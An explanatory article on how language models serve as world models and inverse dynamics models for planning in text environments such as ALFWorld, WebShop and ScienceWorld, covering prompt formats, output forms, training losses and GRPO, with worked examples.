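# Language models as world models and inverse dynamics models for planning in text environments

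## What are a world model and an inverse dynamics model of a text environment?

A text environment is a system that an agent perceives and acts on through text. The oldest examples are text adventure games such as Zork. Newer ones include simulated households, mock online shops and collections of software tools. The agent reads a description, writes a command, reads the reply, and repeats this until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. The agent is now usually a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next.

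A world model of a text environment predicts the description that the environment will return after a given command. An inverse dynamics model infers the command from the descriptions before and after it. A world model is useful because an agent can test a command on it before running the command in an environment where a purchase or a deleted file may be hard to undo. An inverse dynamics model is useful because many records of activity contain the descriptions but not the commands.

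### Four steps in a kitchen

"Put a clean apple in the fridge" is a typical task in ALFWorld, a simulated household that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues introduced in *ALFWorld* (2020). The steps below for this task are invented, but they follow ALFWorld's reply templates. The agent has already found an apple and is standing at the countertop where it lies.

| Step | Command | Reply | What changes in the environment |
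|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | take apple 1 from countertop 1 | You pick up the apple 1 from the countertop 1. | The agent now holds the apple |
| 2 | go to sinkbasin 1 | You arrive at loc 7. On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing. | The agent is at the sink |
| 3 | clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1 | You clean the apple 1 using the sinkbasin 1. | The apple is clean |
| 4 | go to fridge 1 | You arrive at loc 3. The fridge 1 is closed. | The agent is at the fridge |

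Two more commands, one to open the fridge and one to put the apple inside, would finish the task.

The commands are *actions* and the replies are *observations*. The last column concerns the *state*, which is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, including what the agent cannot see. ALFWorld stores its state as a list of logical statements, such as "the player is at the fridge" and "the fridge is closed". Each action is a rule that replaces some statements with others. For example, opening the fridge replaces "the fridge is closed" with "the fridge is open". A separate text generator then turns part of the result into a reply. A *transition* is one full step, from a state through an action to whatever follows.

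The agent's *policy* is how it chooses its next command. The *reward* is a number that measures success. In the kitchen, the simplest reward is 1 when a clean apple is in the fridge and 0 otherwise.

### What the agent cannot see

The reply at step 4 mentions the fridge but not the apple. An agent that had skipped the sink would read exactly the same words, but it would be holding a dirty apple and would not be about to succeed. The agent can't tell from the latest observation alone which situation it is in, so it has to remember step 3. It also doesn't know what is in the fridge until it opens the door.

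This is called partial observability, and it is common in text environments. *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a game that prints "taken" whether the player has picked up a blue key or a red apple. A description may also leave out whether a chest is locked. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" both when a command fails and when it works but changes nothing.

The standard mathematical description of a text environment is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the probability of each observation given the state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step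 t. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information from the past that affects what happens next. The current observation usually does not, so agents work from the *history*, the sequence of observations and actions so far.

### Three conditional distributions

Write s for the state before a step, a for the action and s' for the state after it. Then the three models are three conditional probabilities:

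- World model: p(s' | s, a). The agent is at the sink with an unwashed apple and gives the command to clean it. What is the new state? The agent is still at the sink, and the apple is clean.
- Inverse dynamics model: p(a | s, s'). The apple was dirty before the step and clean after it. Which command did that? "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1".
- Policy: p(a | s). The agent is at the sink with an unwashed apple and wants a clean one in the fridge. What should it do? "clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1".

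The inverse dynamics model and the policy happen to output the same action here, but only the policy depends on the task. If the task were "put an apple on the table", the policy should choose to go to the table instead. The outputs of the world model and the inverse dynamics model would stay the same, because water cleans apples regardless of the task. This is why *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes the task in the policy's inputs and normally omits it from those of the other two models. Bayes' rule relates the three distributions.

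In practice nobody hands the agent s, so its models take the history h as input and predict the next observation o'. For a single text game the prediction then has three ingredients:

p(o' | h, a) = Σ p(s | h) · p(s' | s, a) · p(o' | s', a)

The sum runs over all possible current and next states. The first factor is the probability of the current state given the history, the second is the probability of the transition to the next state, and the third is the probability of the reply given that next state. Suppose the agent now opens the fridge. Under ALFWorld's rules the door is certain to open, so the second factor adds no uncertainty. But the reply will list the fridge's contents, which the history doesn't mention, so all of the uncertainty is in the first factor. A model could have learned the rules of the household perfectly and still get this observation wrong, so errors in predicting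 observations don't necessarily show that a world model has the rules wrong.

Definitions of these terms vary slightly. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts inverse dynamics as one of four components of a one-step world model and excludes only the policy. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits the term "text world model" to a forward predictor, which takes a state and a candidate action and returns a text description of the next state. The narrower definition is more convenient because forward and inverse models take different inputs and make different kinds of errors.

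### One language model, three blanks

A language model completes text, so it can fill in a blank field in a record of one step in the environment. The record has three fields, "before", "action" and "after". The language model acts as a world model when it fills in "after" from the other two fields, and as an inverse dynamics model when it fills in "action" from "before" and "after". If the task replaces "after" in the record, the model that fills in "action" is a policy.

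Real prompts are longer but have this format. *State2State* (2026) prints one for ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab. It contains the task, the number of steps so far, the most recent observations and actions, the current observation and a list of permitted commands. The model has to supply the next action, so this is a policy prompt. The household prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) is also a policy prompt, which lists ten skills and leaves a space after the word "Action". To use either prompt for a world model, one fills in the action and asks for the next observation.

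Zhu explains why neither model needs a special network. A log of someone playing a text game starts with the task, then alternates between observations and actions. A model trained to predict each item in the log from the earlier items learns a policy where the next item is an action, and a world model where it is an observation. If someone rewrites the log so that each action comes after the observation it led to, the same training produces an inverse dynamics model.

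The answers may still be wrong. General text often mentions apples and sinks, but it contains very little about which commands this program accepts or what it prints when a command fails. Zhu cautions that ordinary language-model training does not ensure reliable predictions for unfamiliar actions or over long sequences.

A world model, as the term is used here, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, which one can compare with what the environment really does. Whether language models hold a representation of the world inside their networks is a separate question. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, in whose internal activity researchers found traces of the board. A network might encode the board and still predict the next position wrongly. Li and colleagues also allow a world model to be an ordinary computer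 program, which has no hidden representation.

### The environments that recur

TextWorld is a Python library that generates text games. The user sets the number of rooms and objects, the length of the quest and the vocabulary, and can have the game reveal its full state. In the 2018 version, the same command in the same state always has the same result.

ALFWorld uses the TextWorld engine to make text versions of household tasks from ALFRED, a benchmark for simulated robots. It has six types of task, including heating, cooling or cleaning an object and then putting it somewhere. There are 3,553 training tasks, 140 test tasks in rooms from the training tasks and 134 in new rooms.

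*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a text environment with 30 types of primary-school science task set across ten connected locations. Its 25 kinds of action combine with objects to give roughly 200,000 possible commands per step, most of them pointless. Heat spreads and plants grow or die even when the agent does nothing, so a world model of ScienceWorld has to track these processes as well as the effects of commands.

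*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 shopping requests written by crowd workers. The agent either searches or clicks, and moves between four kinds of page. The reward is the fraction of the requested attributes, options and price limit that the purchase satisfies, multiplied by a factor for buying the right type of product. For example, if a customer wants a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker in black and blue for under 90 dollars, a sneaker that meets every condition except the soft sole gets a reward of 3/4. The list of attributes used to calculate the reward is part of the hidden state.

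StableToolBench tests agents on software tools, which they call through application programming interfaces (APIs). *Notation Matters* (2026) reports that it covers more than 7,000 APIs. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) built it, as described in *StableToolBench*, after finding that only 44.4% of calls to the tools in an earlier benchmark still worked. Their server first looks for a stored reply, then tries the real tool. If both fail, GPT-4 Turbo generates a reply from the tool's documentation and up to five real examples. A language model therefore acts as a world model in part of this environment, so testing another model's predictions against the environment's replies may mean comparing one language model with another.

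*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the web navigation benchmark most like the kitchen, because an agent can try different actions and see their results. It hosts working copies of a shop, a forum, a software-development site and a content management system, with 812 tasks. An agent can read each page as an accessibility tree, a compact outline of its buttons, links and text. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) instead contains recordings of the actions people took in over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. These recordings show real pages, but not what would have happened after a different click.

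### Two ways of training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model further, after its general training, on examples of one particular kind. Each example pairs a prompt with a correct answer, and training adjusts the network's weights to make that answer more probable. The answer used depends on which model is being trained. Step 3 in the kitchen can provide an example for all three, with the reply as the answer for a world model and the command as the answer for an inverse dynamics model or a policy. Training a policy to copy recorded actions is called behaviour cloning. Its known weakness is that the policy learns only from situations the original player got into, and a single mistake can lead it into a situation that isn't in the records.

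Reinforcement learning trains a model using a reward instead of correct answers. The model produces *rollouts*, which are sequences of steps taken under its current policy, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. A policy trained this way can outperform the examples it learned from, but it needs many attempts, and rewards are often sparse. In most text games, according to Côté and colleagues, even the best possible play earns a positive reward only once every 10 to 20 steps. Researchers call the method *model-based* if the agent also uses a world model and *model-free* if it does not. Reinforcement learning can also train the world model, by rewarding predictions that are close to the real next state.

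### From control theory to language models

Both kinds of model are much older than language models. Control engineers fit equations of motion to recorded data and plan with them. In model predictive control, the controller plans several actions ahead, carries out only the first, and plans again from the new measurement. Inverse dynamics comes from robotics, where it means calculating the forces that produce a desired movement. In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's 1991 Dyna architecture let an agent learn partly from simulated experience. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber revived the term "world model" with networks that learned to simulate visual environments.

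Text made the problem harder in one respect, because a text game has far more possible actions than a video game with a handful of buttons. A command in the game Zork 1 can have up to five words from a vocabulary of 697, which gives about 1.64 × 10^14 combinations, but only about 13 commands change anything in an average state. These figures come from *Modeling Worlds in Text* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021), which introduced JerichoWorld, a dataset of transitions from human-written text games. Its training set has 24,198 examples from 27 games, and its test set has 7,836 from nine others. Each example includes the text, the commands that would change something, and a *knowledge graph* of the state, which is a set of triples such as "you, have, brass lantern". A program collected the examples by following each game's published solution and regularly departing from it to try random valid commands.

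In *Learning Knowledge Graph-based World Models of Textual Environments* (2021), the same two researchers, Ammanabrolu and Riedl, trained a world model called the Worldformer on this data. It simultaneously predicts the triples that an action adds to the graph and the commands that will be valid next. Predicting additions is enough because simple rules give the deletions. For example, an object can be in only one place, so if the apple is now in the agent's hand, it is no longer on the countertop. On the nine unseen games, hand-written rules recovered 4.7% of the triples exactly, and an earlier question-answering system recovered 32.8%. The Worldformer improved on earlier methods overall, but in Zork 1 it recovered 21.6%, compared with 24.6% for the question-answering system. Its input also included the true graph of the current state, taken from the game engine, which an ordinary agent doesn't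 have.

In *Learning Object-Oriented Dynamics for Planning from Text*, Liu, Adhikari and colleagues (2022) dealt with the hidden state more directly. Their model keeps a memory graph of the objects it has encountered, identifies which ones an action affects, and predicts a belief about their new states. A planner that used these predictions learned from less experience than model-free agents and scored higher. Later that year, in *PLM-based World Models for Text-based Games*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2022) argued that pre-trained language models already provide most of what a world model needs. They improved on the Worldformer's kind of prediction by having a pre-trained language model fill in verb templates and objects.

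From 2023, researchers increasingly dropped the graph, and often the training too. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023) describes an early example, Reasoning via Planning, which prompts one large language model in two ways, to propose the next action and to predict the state that action would lead to. The field has grown quickly since 2025, and the survey by Li and colleagues covers models that predict web pages, terminal output, and replies from software tools and human users.

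## How does a language model predict the next state?

A language model acts as a world model by completing a prompt that contains the situation and a candidate action. Most design choices concern what goes into that prompt and what form the answer takes.

### From prompt to prediction

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) gives a full example from ALFWorld in which the task is to put a knife on a side table. The prompt contains the task, the earlier observations and actions, the current observation and a candidate action, "go to countertop 1". It also contains an instruction to reason briefly and then write the next observation between two markers.

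The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole predicted observation, made up of tokens w₁ to wₙ, is therefore a product:

p(o' | prompt) = p(w₁ | prompt) · p(w₂ | prompt, w₁) · … · p(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

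A setting called temperature controls how the program picks each token. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it sometimes picks others.

In the example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for this purpose reasoned that countertops usually hold kitchen items, then predicted a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop held twelve objects, including two butter knives, two forks and a spoon, but no knife. ALFWorld treats a butter knife as a different object from a knife, so the plausible prediction was wrong about the knife, the one object the task required. As with the closed fridge, the prompt didn't reveal what was on the countertop.

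The program passes the text between the markers to the agent as though the environment had returned it, and adds that text to the history for the next prediction. In *From Word to World* (2025), the model also returns a 0 or 1 with each observation to indicate whether the agent has completed the task, so a single call supplies both the observation and the reward.

A language model needs a detailed prompt to simulate a computer terminal. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team, divides this prompt into five parts: a description of the prediction task, the permitted actions, the initial state, some example steps, and optional instructions for the specific simulation. The initial state in its example lists the operating system, the installed software and the free disk space. If the prompt lists Python 3.10.12 as installed, the correct reply to a command asking for the Python version is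 certain. Otherwise, the model can only guess. The optional instructions can impose conditions that rarely occur naturally, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation.

### Four forms of output

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a kitchen with a stove, a sink and a cup in the sink. The agent turns on the sink, and the cup fills with water. The simplified outputs below illustrate how a model could describe this change.

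| Form | Output after "turn on sink" | Cost in tokens | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation | You turn on the sink. The sink is on. In it is a cup full of water. The stove is off. | Grows with everything in view | Drops or alters something the action did not touch |
| Change only | The sink is now on. The cup is now full of water. | Grows with the number of changes | Leaves out a change, so the old value survives |
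| Structured record | {"stove": {"on": false}, "sink": {"on": true, "contains": ["cup"]}, "cup": {"contains": ["water"]}} | High, because it repeats the name of every property | Valid format with a wrong or outdated value |
| Pair of judgments | Possible: yes, the sink is off. Effect: the sink is on. | Low per answer, but needs two predictions and a comparison with the state | Misses effects that depend on what else is in the room |

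The length of the prediction matters because the model generates its output one token at a time, which is slower and usually more expensive than reading a prompt of the same length. Wang, Todd and colleagues worked with 31 small text games whose states contain 10.4 objects on average. If an action changes two of those objects, a full record of the next state has about five times as many entries as a record of the changes. Most of the extra entries are copies, and the model can make a mistake in copying each one.

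Wang, Todd and colleagues' change-only format is a structured record with two lists, one of objects that are new or different and one of objects that have gone. A program can apply both lists to a copy of the old state. If nothing has changed, both lists should be empty. In 2024, GPT-4 did much better with this format than with full records when nothing changed, but usually did worse when something did. The researchers suggest that the change-only format did worse because it is more complicated, and GPT-4 already wrote full records in the correct format most of the time.

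The survey of text world models by Li and colleagues recommends full output for text games and other environments with short observations, where the agent needs a complete description at every step. Change-only output suits web pages because a page can run to thousands of tokens, while a click usually alters only a few elements. Several web agents use this format to compare candidate actions. But a description of the latest change leaves out the rest of the page, and in one comparison change-only output degraded fastest as plans got longer. Some systems have the model write the change first and then the complete observation.

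Another problem is that structured records often contain values that nobody could predict. If an agent looks up a customer in a database, the model can't know the customer's ID number. For its customer-service tasks, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* therefore has the model predict only the names and types of the fields, such as a text field called "customer_id". This was meant to stop the model from memorising database values during training. The prediction lets an agent plan on receiving an ID, but doesn't give it the ID to use in a later command.

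### Preconditions and effects

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Making Large Language Models into World Models with Precondition and Effect Knowledge*, built a world model for cooking, which they chose because most steps in a recipe depend on earlier ones. They fine-tuned two copies of FLAN-T5-large, a small language model. Given an action, one copy lists its preconditions, the facts that must hold before anyone can carry it out, and the other lists its effects. GPT-4 then compares these lists with a description of the current state. The action is possible if the state meets all the preconditions. To produce the next state, GPT-4 adds the effects to the current state and deletes whatever contradicts them.

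No suitable training data existed, so GPT-4 wrote it as well. It drafted a plan for a dish, added or removed steps to make the plan coherent, and wrote preconditions and effects for each step. It then rewrote or dropped steps that were still unconnected to the rest. The researchers discarded the 5% of plans with the most unconnected preconditions and effects, leaving more than 2,000 plans of about 20 steps each.

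Crowd workers checked 30 random items at each stage. They judged 93% of the training examples reasonable, along with 77% of the predicted preconditions, 70% of the predicted effects and 63% of the complete state transitions. These samples are small, so the 63% (19 items) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 80%. In an automatic test on 200 cases, half of them valid, the system correctly judged whether an action was possible 81.5% of the time. But the test's answers came from the same GPT-4 plans, with states that GPT-4o had helped assemble. The test used no real or simulated kitchen, so the score measures agreement with GPT-4 about cooking.

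Xie and colleagues also asked whether a planner could use the model. For 83.5% of 200 unseen actions, every precondition matched an effect of some action in the training data. This is encouraging, but they matched each precondition separately, so the test did not show that one sequence of actions could satisfy all of them together.

A more basic limitation is that the effects model receives only the action as input. "Turn on sink" always makes the sink run, but it fills a cup only if one is in the sink. Without the state, the model can't distinguish these cases, and the comparison step that follows doesn't resolve this because it only adds the listed effects and removes contradictions.

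*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) keeps the check on preconditions but gives the language model the whole scenario. The model confirms that the action is available, checks its preconditions, works out the result, updates the state and writes a reply. Its predictions are more dependable because the scenario's author has specified the preconditions and what each action returns. However, this requires someone to write the rules of the environment in advance.

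### Action-driven and environment-driven change

Turning on the sink directly changes only the sink. The cup fills because water is now running, and a cup that the agent put there later would fill too. Wang, Todd and colleagues call the first kind of change action-driven and the second environment-driven. They split the prediction into three functions, where c is the context (the rules of the game and the task), r the reward and d a flag for whether the game is over:

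- s_act = F_act(c, s, a)
- s' = F_env(c, s_act)
- (r, d) = F_R(c, a, s')

F_act turns the sink on and leaves the cup empty. F_env then applies the changes the environment makes by itself at each time step, without taking the action as an input. Here, it fills any container under running water. F_R then applies the scoring rules to the result. If the task is to fill the cup, F_R awards the points and ends the game.

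Environment-driven change can also happen when the action achieves nothing. In one example from their prompts, the agent tries to eat a dishwasher, and the state still changes because time passes in the game.

A language model can compute the three functions in separate calls or in one. One call takes less compute, because each separate call has to read the state again. But when GPT-4 computed all three at once, it tended to predict the action's direct change and leave out the environment's changes, including some that it predicted correctly on their own. Environment-driven changes were harder even when tested separately. In 2024, GPT-4 got at most 49.7% of them right, compared with 77.1% of action-driven ones. For these tests, the researchers gave F_env the true intermediate state. In practice it would receive the output of F_act, including any errors, so the separate scores overstate how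 well a chain of calls would do.

### Rules in the prompt

The context c is important because it is the language model's only source for game rules that differ from those of the ordinary world. Wang, Todd and colleagues compared rules written by an expert, rules that GPT-4 wrote after reading the game's source code, and no rules. Accuracy was about the same with either set of rules, and it was lower in most conditions without them. The drop was largest for predictions of the reward and the end of the game, where GPT-4's accuracy was 92.1% with the rules it had written and 61.5% with none.

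Usually there is no source code to read, so the rules have to come from experience. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, automated this in a small text game in which water makes seeds grow, a grown plant feeds a small herbivore and two grown plants feed a big one. An exploring agent collects 150 transitions. A language model reads them and proposes a set of rules, H, in plain English. A second language model, which serves as the world model, scores the rules by how probable they make the transitions that really occurred:

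score(H) = Σ log p(s' | s, a, H)

At this stage, the program gives the world model the true next state and multiplies the probabilities of that state's tokens, as in the formula for p(o' | prompt) above, so the model doesn't generate anything. New rules replace the old ones if they score higher. If they score lower, they still replace them with probability e^(new score − old score), which lets the search escape from rules that are good but not the best. The process runs 400 times, each time making five proposals and then collecting new transitions. In the most successful version without hand-written exploration, the explorer's reward is −log p(s' | s, a, H), so it learns to seek out transitions that the current rules predict badly.

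In the final test, a program restricted the world model to next states that are valid in the game and checked whether the true next state was among the model's three most probable. When a plant or animal grew, the true state was never in the top three without rules. With the learned rules, it was in the top three 74% of the time for plants, 29% for big herbivores and 2% for small ones. However, the rules lowered accuracy for picking up a single object from 100% to 67%. The growth results come from only 21 test transitions, three of them with big herbivores.

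Levy and colleagues found that natural-language rules had no advantage over fine-tuning when they changed the wording of a game's observations. Accuracy on growth fell to zero with the rules from every explorer. The same model fine-tuned on the collected transitions had been perfect in the original game, and in the reworded one its accuracy was 7% for plants, 21% for small herbivores and 67% for big ones. Rules should have transferred better, because a rule such as "plants need water" stays true when the environment changes, but the learned rules included copied examples in the old wording. Both language models in the experiment were Phi-3-mini, which was small even for its time, so a stronger model might write more general rules.

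### When the state is too large for a prompt

To predict the next state, a language model needs facts about the current state as well as rules for how the environment changes. A company's digital workspace may hold millions of files and records, far more than a prompt can contain. The usual solution is to choose some documents or write a summary before the prediction starts. If the chosen documents or summary omit a relevant record, the model has to invent that record's contents.

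*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the model look up information while it predicts the next state. The model can read files, list records and run read-only queries, up to six times per prediction. For example, to predict the reply to a refund request, it might read the customer's record to find the account, the account to find the policy, and the policy to find an exception that determines the reply. The model can't know which policy to read until it has read the account.

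Suppose an answer lies at the end of a chain of D lookups, each of which points to one of K possible items. A model that chooses each lookup after seeing the previous result needs at most D + 1 reads. A method that must choose all its reads in advance provably needs at least (1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D, where δ is the allowed error rate and β is the length of the answer in bits. With three lookups, ten possible items for each, a 10% error rate and a 100-bit answer, the model needs at most 4 reads and the other method at least 890. The bound applies when there is no advance information about where the chain leads. A model given a summary that already contains the right policy needs no lookups.

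If the agent proposes to replace one word in a long document, a language model may alter other words when it writes out the new version, even if it has looked up the original. The system therefore lets the model write a short Python program that makes the replacement, and uses the program's output as the prediction. It also makes each prediction in a separate model call that returns only the result, so the evidence doesn't accumulate in the main prompt. Without these separate calls, token use on a set of 64 office tasks rose about ninefold.

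Prediction is harder when the agent considers several actions in a row, because the system never carries out the proposed actions and the real environment stays unchanged. If the first proposed action deletes a file, a later lookup will still find it, so the model has to account for the deletion when it predicts later states.

When agents used the new system's predictions to choose among courses of action, their success rate averaged 40 percentage points higher than with a model that predicted from a single prompt, and 12 points higher than with *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s trained model. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of choosing lookups one at a time, because only the new system could consult the live environment.

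Sometimes a language model cannot even read from the original system, for example because it is no longer accessible. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with Trace2Env, which works from recordings of past interactions. A language model first turns the recordings into a reference book of action formats, observed transitions and general rules, and notes the evidence for each. During a simulation, the world model uses this book and two separate records of the current episode, one of the facts that now hold and one of everything that has happened.

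The separate record of facts matters when an action has no visible effect. Deleting report.txt in a terminal may print nothing, but a later command to display the file should produce an error. For each action, the model proposes an observation and a list of changes to the recorded facts. A program tests the changes on a copy of the record and accepts or rejects them. Another check keeps facts from old recordings out of the new episode. The model may use a recording to learn how a terminal displays a file, but not as evidence that the file exists now. Long and colleagues report that predictions improved over ordinary prompting on all five qualities that a GPT-5.2 judge rated, including factual accuracy and consistency.

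### When several replies are possible

Checking whether a file exists has only two possible results, but a customer may answer the same message in many ways. In an example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, an agent explains to a customer how to check the settings on a phone that can't send picture messages. Before predicting the customer's reply, the world model lists three possibilities: the customer finds the settings correct, finds a mistake and asks how to fix it, or can't find the settings. It then predicts that the customer will report that the settings are correct but the messages still don't go through. The actual reply, written by another language model playing the customer, matches on both points and adds that the customer is getting frustrated.

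A single prediction can be good enough, but it leaves out the other possible outcomes. If a customer's problem persists in 60% of cases and disappears in 40%, a model at temperature 0 will predict the same reply every time, probably that the problem persists. An agent relying on that prediction would never prepare for the problem being solved. Running the same prompt many times at a higher temperature and counting the outcomes gives an estimate of the distribution. One can also compute the probability of a particular reply from its tokens, but the customer could say "it still doesn't work" in hundreds of ways, each with a tiny probability, so the wordings have to be grouped by meaning first.

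Repeated predictions also disagree when the outcome is fixed but the model lacks the facts, as with the contents of a closed fridge. The agent can find out what is in the fridge by looking inside, but it cannot look up what a customer will decide to say. Li, Inan and colleagues found that agents did better when the model made up to four independent predictions of each step and merged them into one. Merging makes sense for the fridge because only one answer is right, but for the customer it would discard alternatives that the agent ought to prepare for. The distinction also matters for exploration, because an explorer rewarded for surprise, like the one in WorldLLM, can get stuck on random events that no rule could predict.

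## How are language models trained to predict transitions?

A language model can learn from recordings of an environment what general text leaves out, such as the exact replies ALFWorld prints. Researchers usually fine-tune the model on recorded transitions, and some then improve it with reinforcement learning.

### The training loss

For each step of a recording, write oₜ₊₁ for the observation that followed action aₜ, hₜ for the history before that action, and c for the instructions at the top of the prompt. Fine-tuning looks for the network weights θ that make the recorded observations as probable as possible. Their combined probability is the product of their token probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the result into a *loss*, a number that training tries to reduce:

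L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | c, hₜ, aₜ) = −Σₜ Σᵢ log p_θ(wₜ,ᵢ | c, hₜ, aₜ, wₜ,₁ … wₜ,ᵢ₋₁)

Here wₜ,ᵢ is the i-th token of observation oₜ₊₁. If the true reply is "The fridge 1 is closed" and the model gives "closed" a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss, compared with 2.30 if the probability were 0.1.

The model reads the whole log, but only the tokens of the observations count:

| Part of the log | Text | Counts in the loss |
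|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Predict the household's next reply. | No |
| Action | clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1 | No |
| Observation | You clean the apple 1 using the sinkbasin 1. | Yes |
| Action | go to fridge 1 | No |
| Observation | You arrive at loc 3. The fridge 1 is closed. | Yes |

During fine-tuning, the history always contains the true earlier observations. When the model later simulates an environment for many steps, the history contains its own predictions, including any mistakes, so its inputs are unlike those it trained on. The loss also gives every token the same weight, even though the name of the one product the agent needs may be only a handful of the about 350 tokens in a WebShop page.

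Many software tools repeat their input, so some replies contain almost nothing for the model to learn. *Qwen-AgentWorld* compares the words in each action with the words in its reply. If an action has ten different words and the reply repeats eight of them and adds two, the reply is mostly an echo, and only 5% of such tokens enter the loss. When the agent opens a file, all the tokens in the file's contents enter the loss. Echoes stay in the history because later replies may depend on them.

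### Where the recordings come from

The most systematic study of this kind of training is *From Word to World*, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) posted in December 2025 and published in revised form in July 2026. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five environments: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, TextWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench. For training data, they had GPT-4o act in the first four for up to 50 turns per attempt and collected 40,000 trajectories (complete recorded attempts) each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop. ALFWorld has only 2,420 training tasks in this set-up, so GPT-4o tried each about 17 times. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing records of single tool calls.

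The training data includes failed attempts. GPT-4o succeeds on only 29% of the test tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop, so discarding failures would probably have removed most of the data. The model also learns to predict whether the task is complete, in addition to the next page. If every recorded purchase were the right one, it would learn that buying anything means success, and it would predict success even when an agent bought the wrong shoes.

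Variety among the recorded agents matters for a similar reason. In ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues compared a world model trained on 4,000 trajectories from GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 from each of four agents. They measured the consistency ratio, which is an agent's success rate when the action sequences it found in the world model are replayed in the real environment, divided by its success rate when it acts there directly. With the mixed data, the ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini, which was in neither training set. The average for four unseen agents rose from 0.83 to 0.91, although it fell for one of them. GPT-4o-mini solves only about 13% of the tasks directly, so its gain is based on few successes.

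But too many failures can hurt training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (RWML) collects recordings from the model being trained instead of a stronger one. In ALFWorld, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's actions were invalid. Without filtering, these transitions dominated the training and the model collapsed. With scripted recordings that contained no invalid actions, leaving out the filter no longer caused a large drop in performance.

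In *From Word to World*, the world model's prompt for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld includes the full initial state, which the agent can't see. For example, an ALFWorld prompt might say that a closed fridge contains a bowl, a cup, a lettuce and a tomato. This removes most of the uncertainty about hidden objects, so the model mainly has to learn the environment's rules and wording. The setup suits someone who is generating simulated households and can choose what is in the fridge, but an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen would not have this information. The prompts for TextWorld, WebShop and StableToolBench did not include the full initial state.

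### How much data, and how large a model?

Li and colleagues varied the amount of training data from 1,000 to 160,000 examples and measured how often the predicted next state exactly matched the real one. In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off at about 20,000 trajectories. In WebShop, accuracy kept rising up to roughly 70,000, which was all the WebShop data they had, so more data might have raised it further. In StableToolBench, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

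They also trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). In the three text games, the 1.5-billion-parameter model already captured most of the dynamics, and larger models improved on it only a little. In WebShop and StableToolBench, accuracy continued to rise with size.

The likely explanation is that the text games have a limited set of rules and reply templates, which a small model can learn completely. A page of search results depends on a catalogue that isn't in the prompt, and each software tool has its own format and data. More examples and parameters help with these, but training can't cover every product or tool.

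### Reinforcement learning with GRPO

Fine-tuning makes the recorded text more probable, which isn't quite the same as making predictions correct. Reinforcement learning instead scores complete predictions that the model writes. Any program can compute the score, and the model can reason before it answers even though the recordings contain no reasoning.

The usual algorithm is *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers developed in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers, and each answer's reward is compared with the others in the group. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation, is the answer's *advantage*:

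Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Suppose the action is "go to fridge 1", the true reply is the one in the log above, and a prediction earns 1 if it matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The model samples four predictions:

| Sampled prediction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| You arrive at loc 3. The fridge 1 is closed. | 1 | +1.73 |
| You arrive at loc 3. The fridge 1 is open. In it, you see a lettuce 1. | 0 | −0.58 |
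| You arrive at loc 3. On the fridge 1, you see nothing. | 0 | −0.58 |
| Nothing happens. | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct prediction has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73. Training makes its tokens more probable and those of the other three less probable. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

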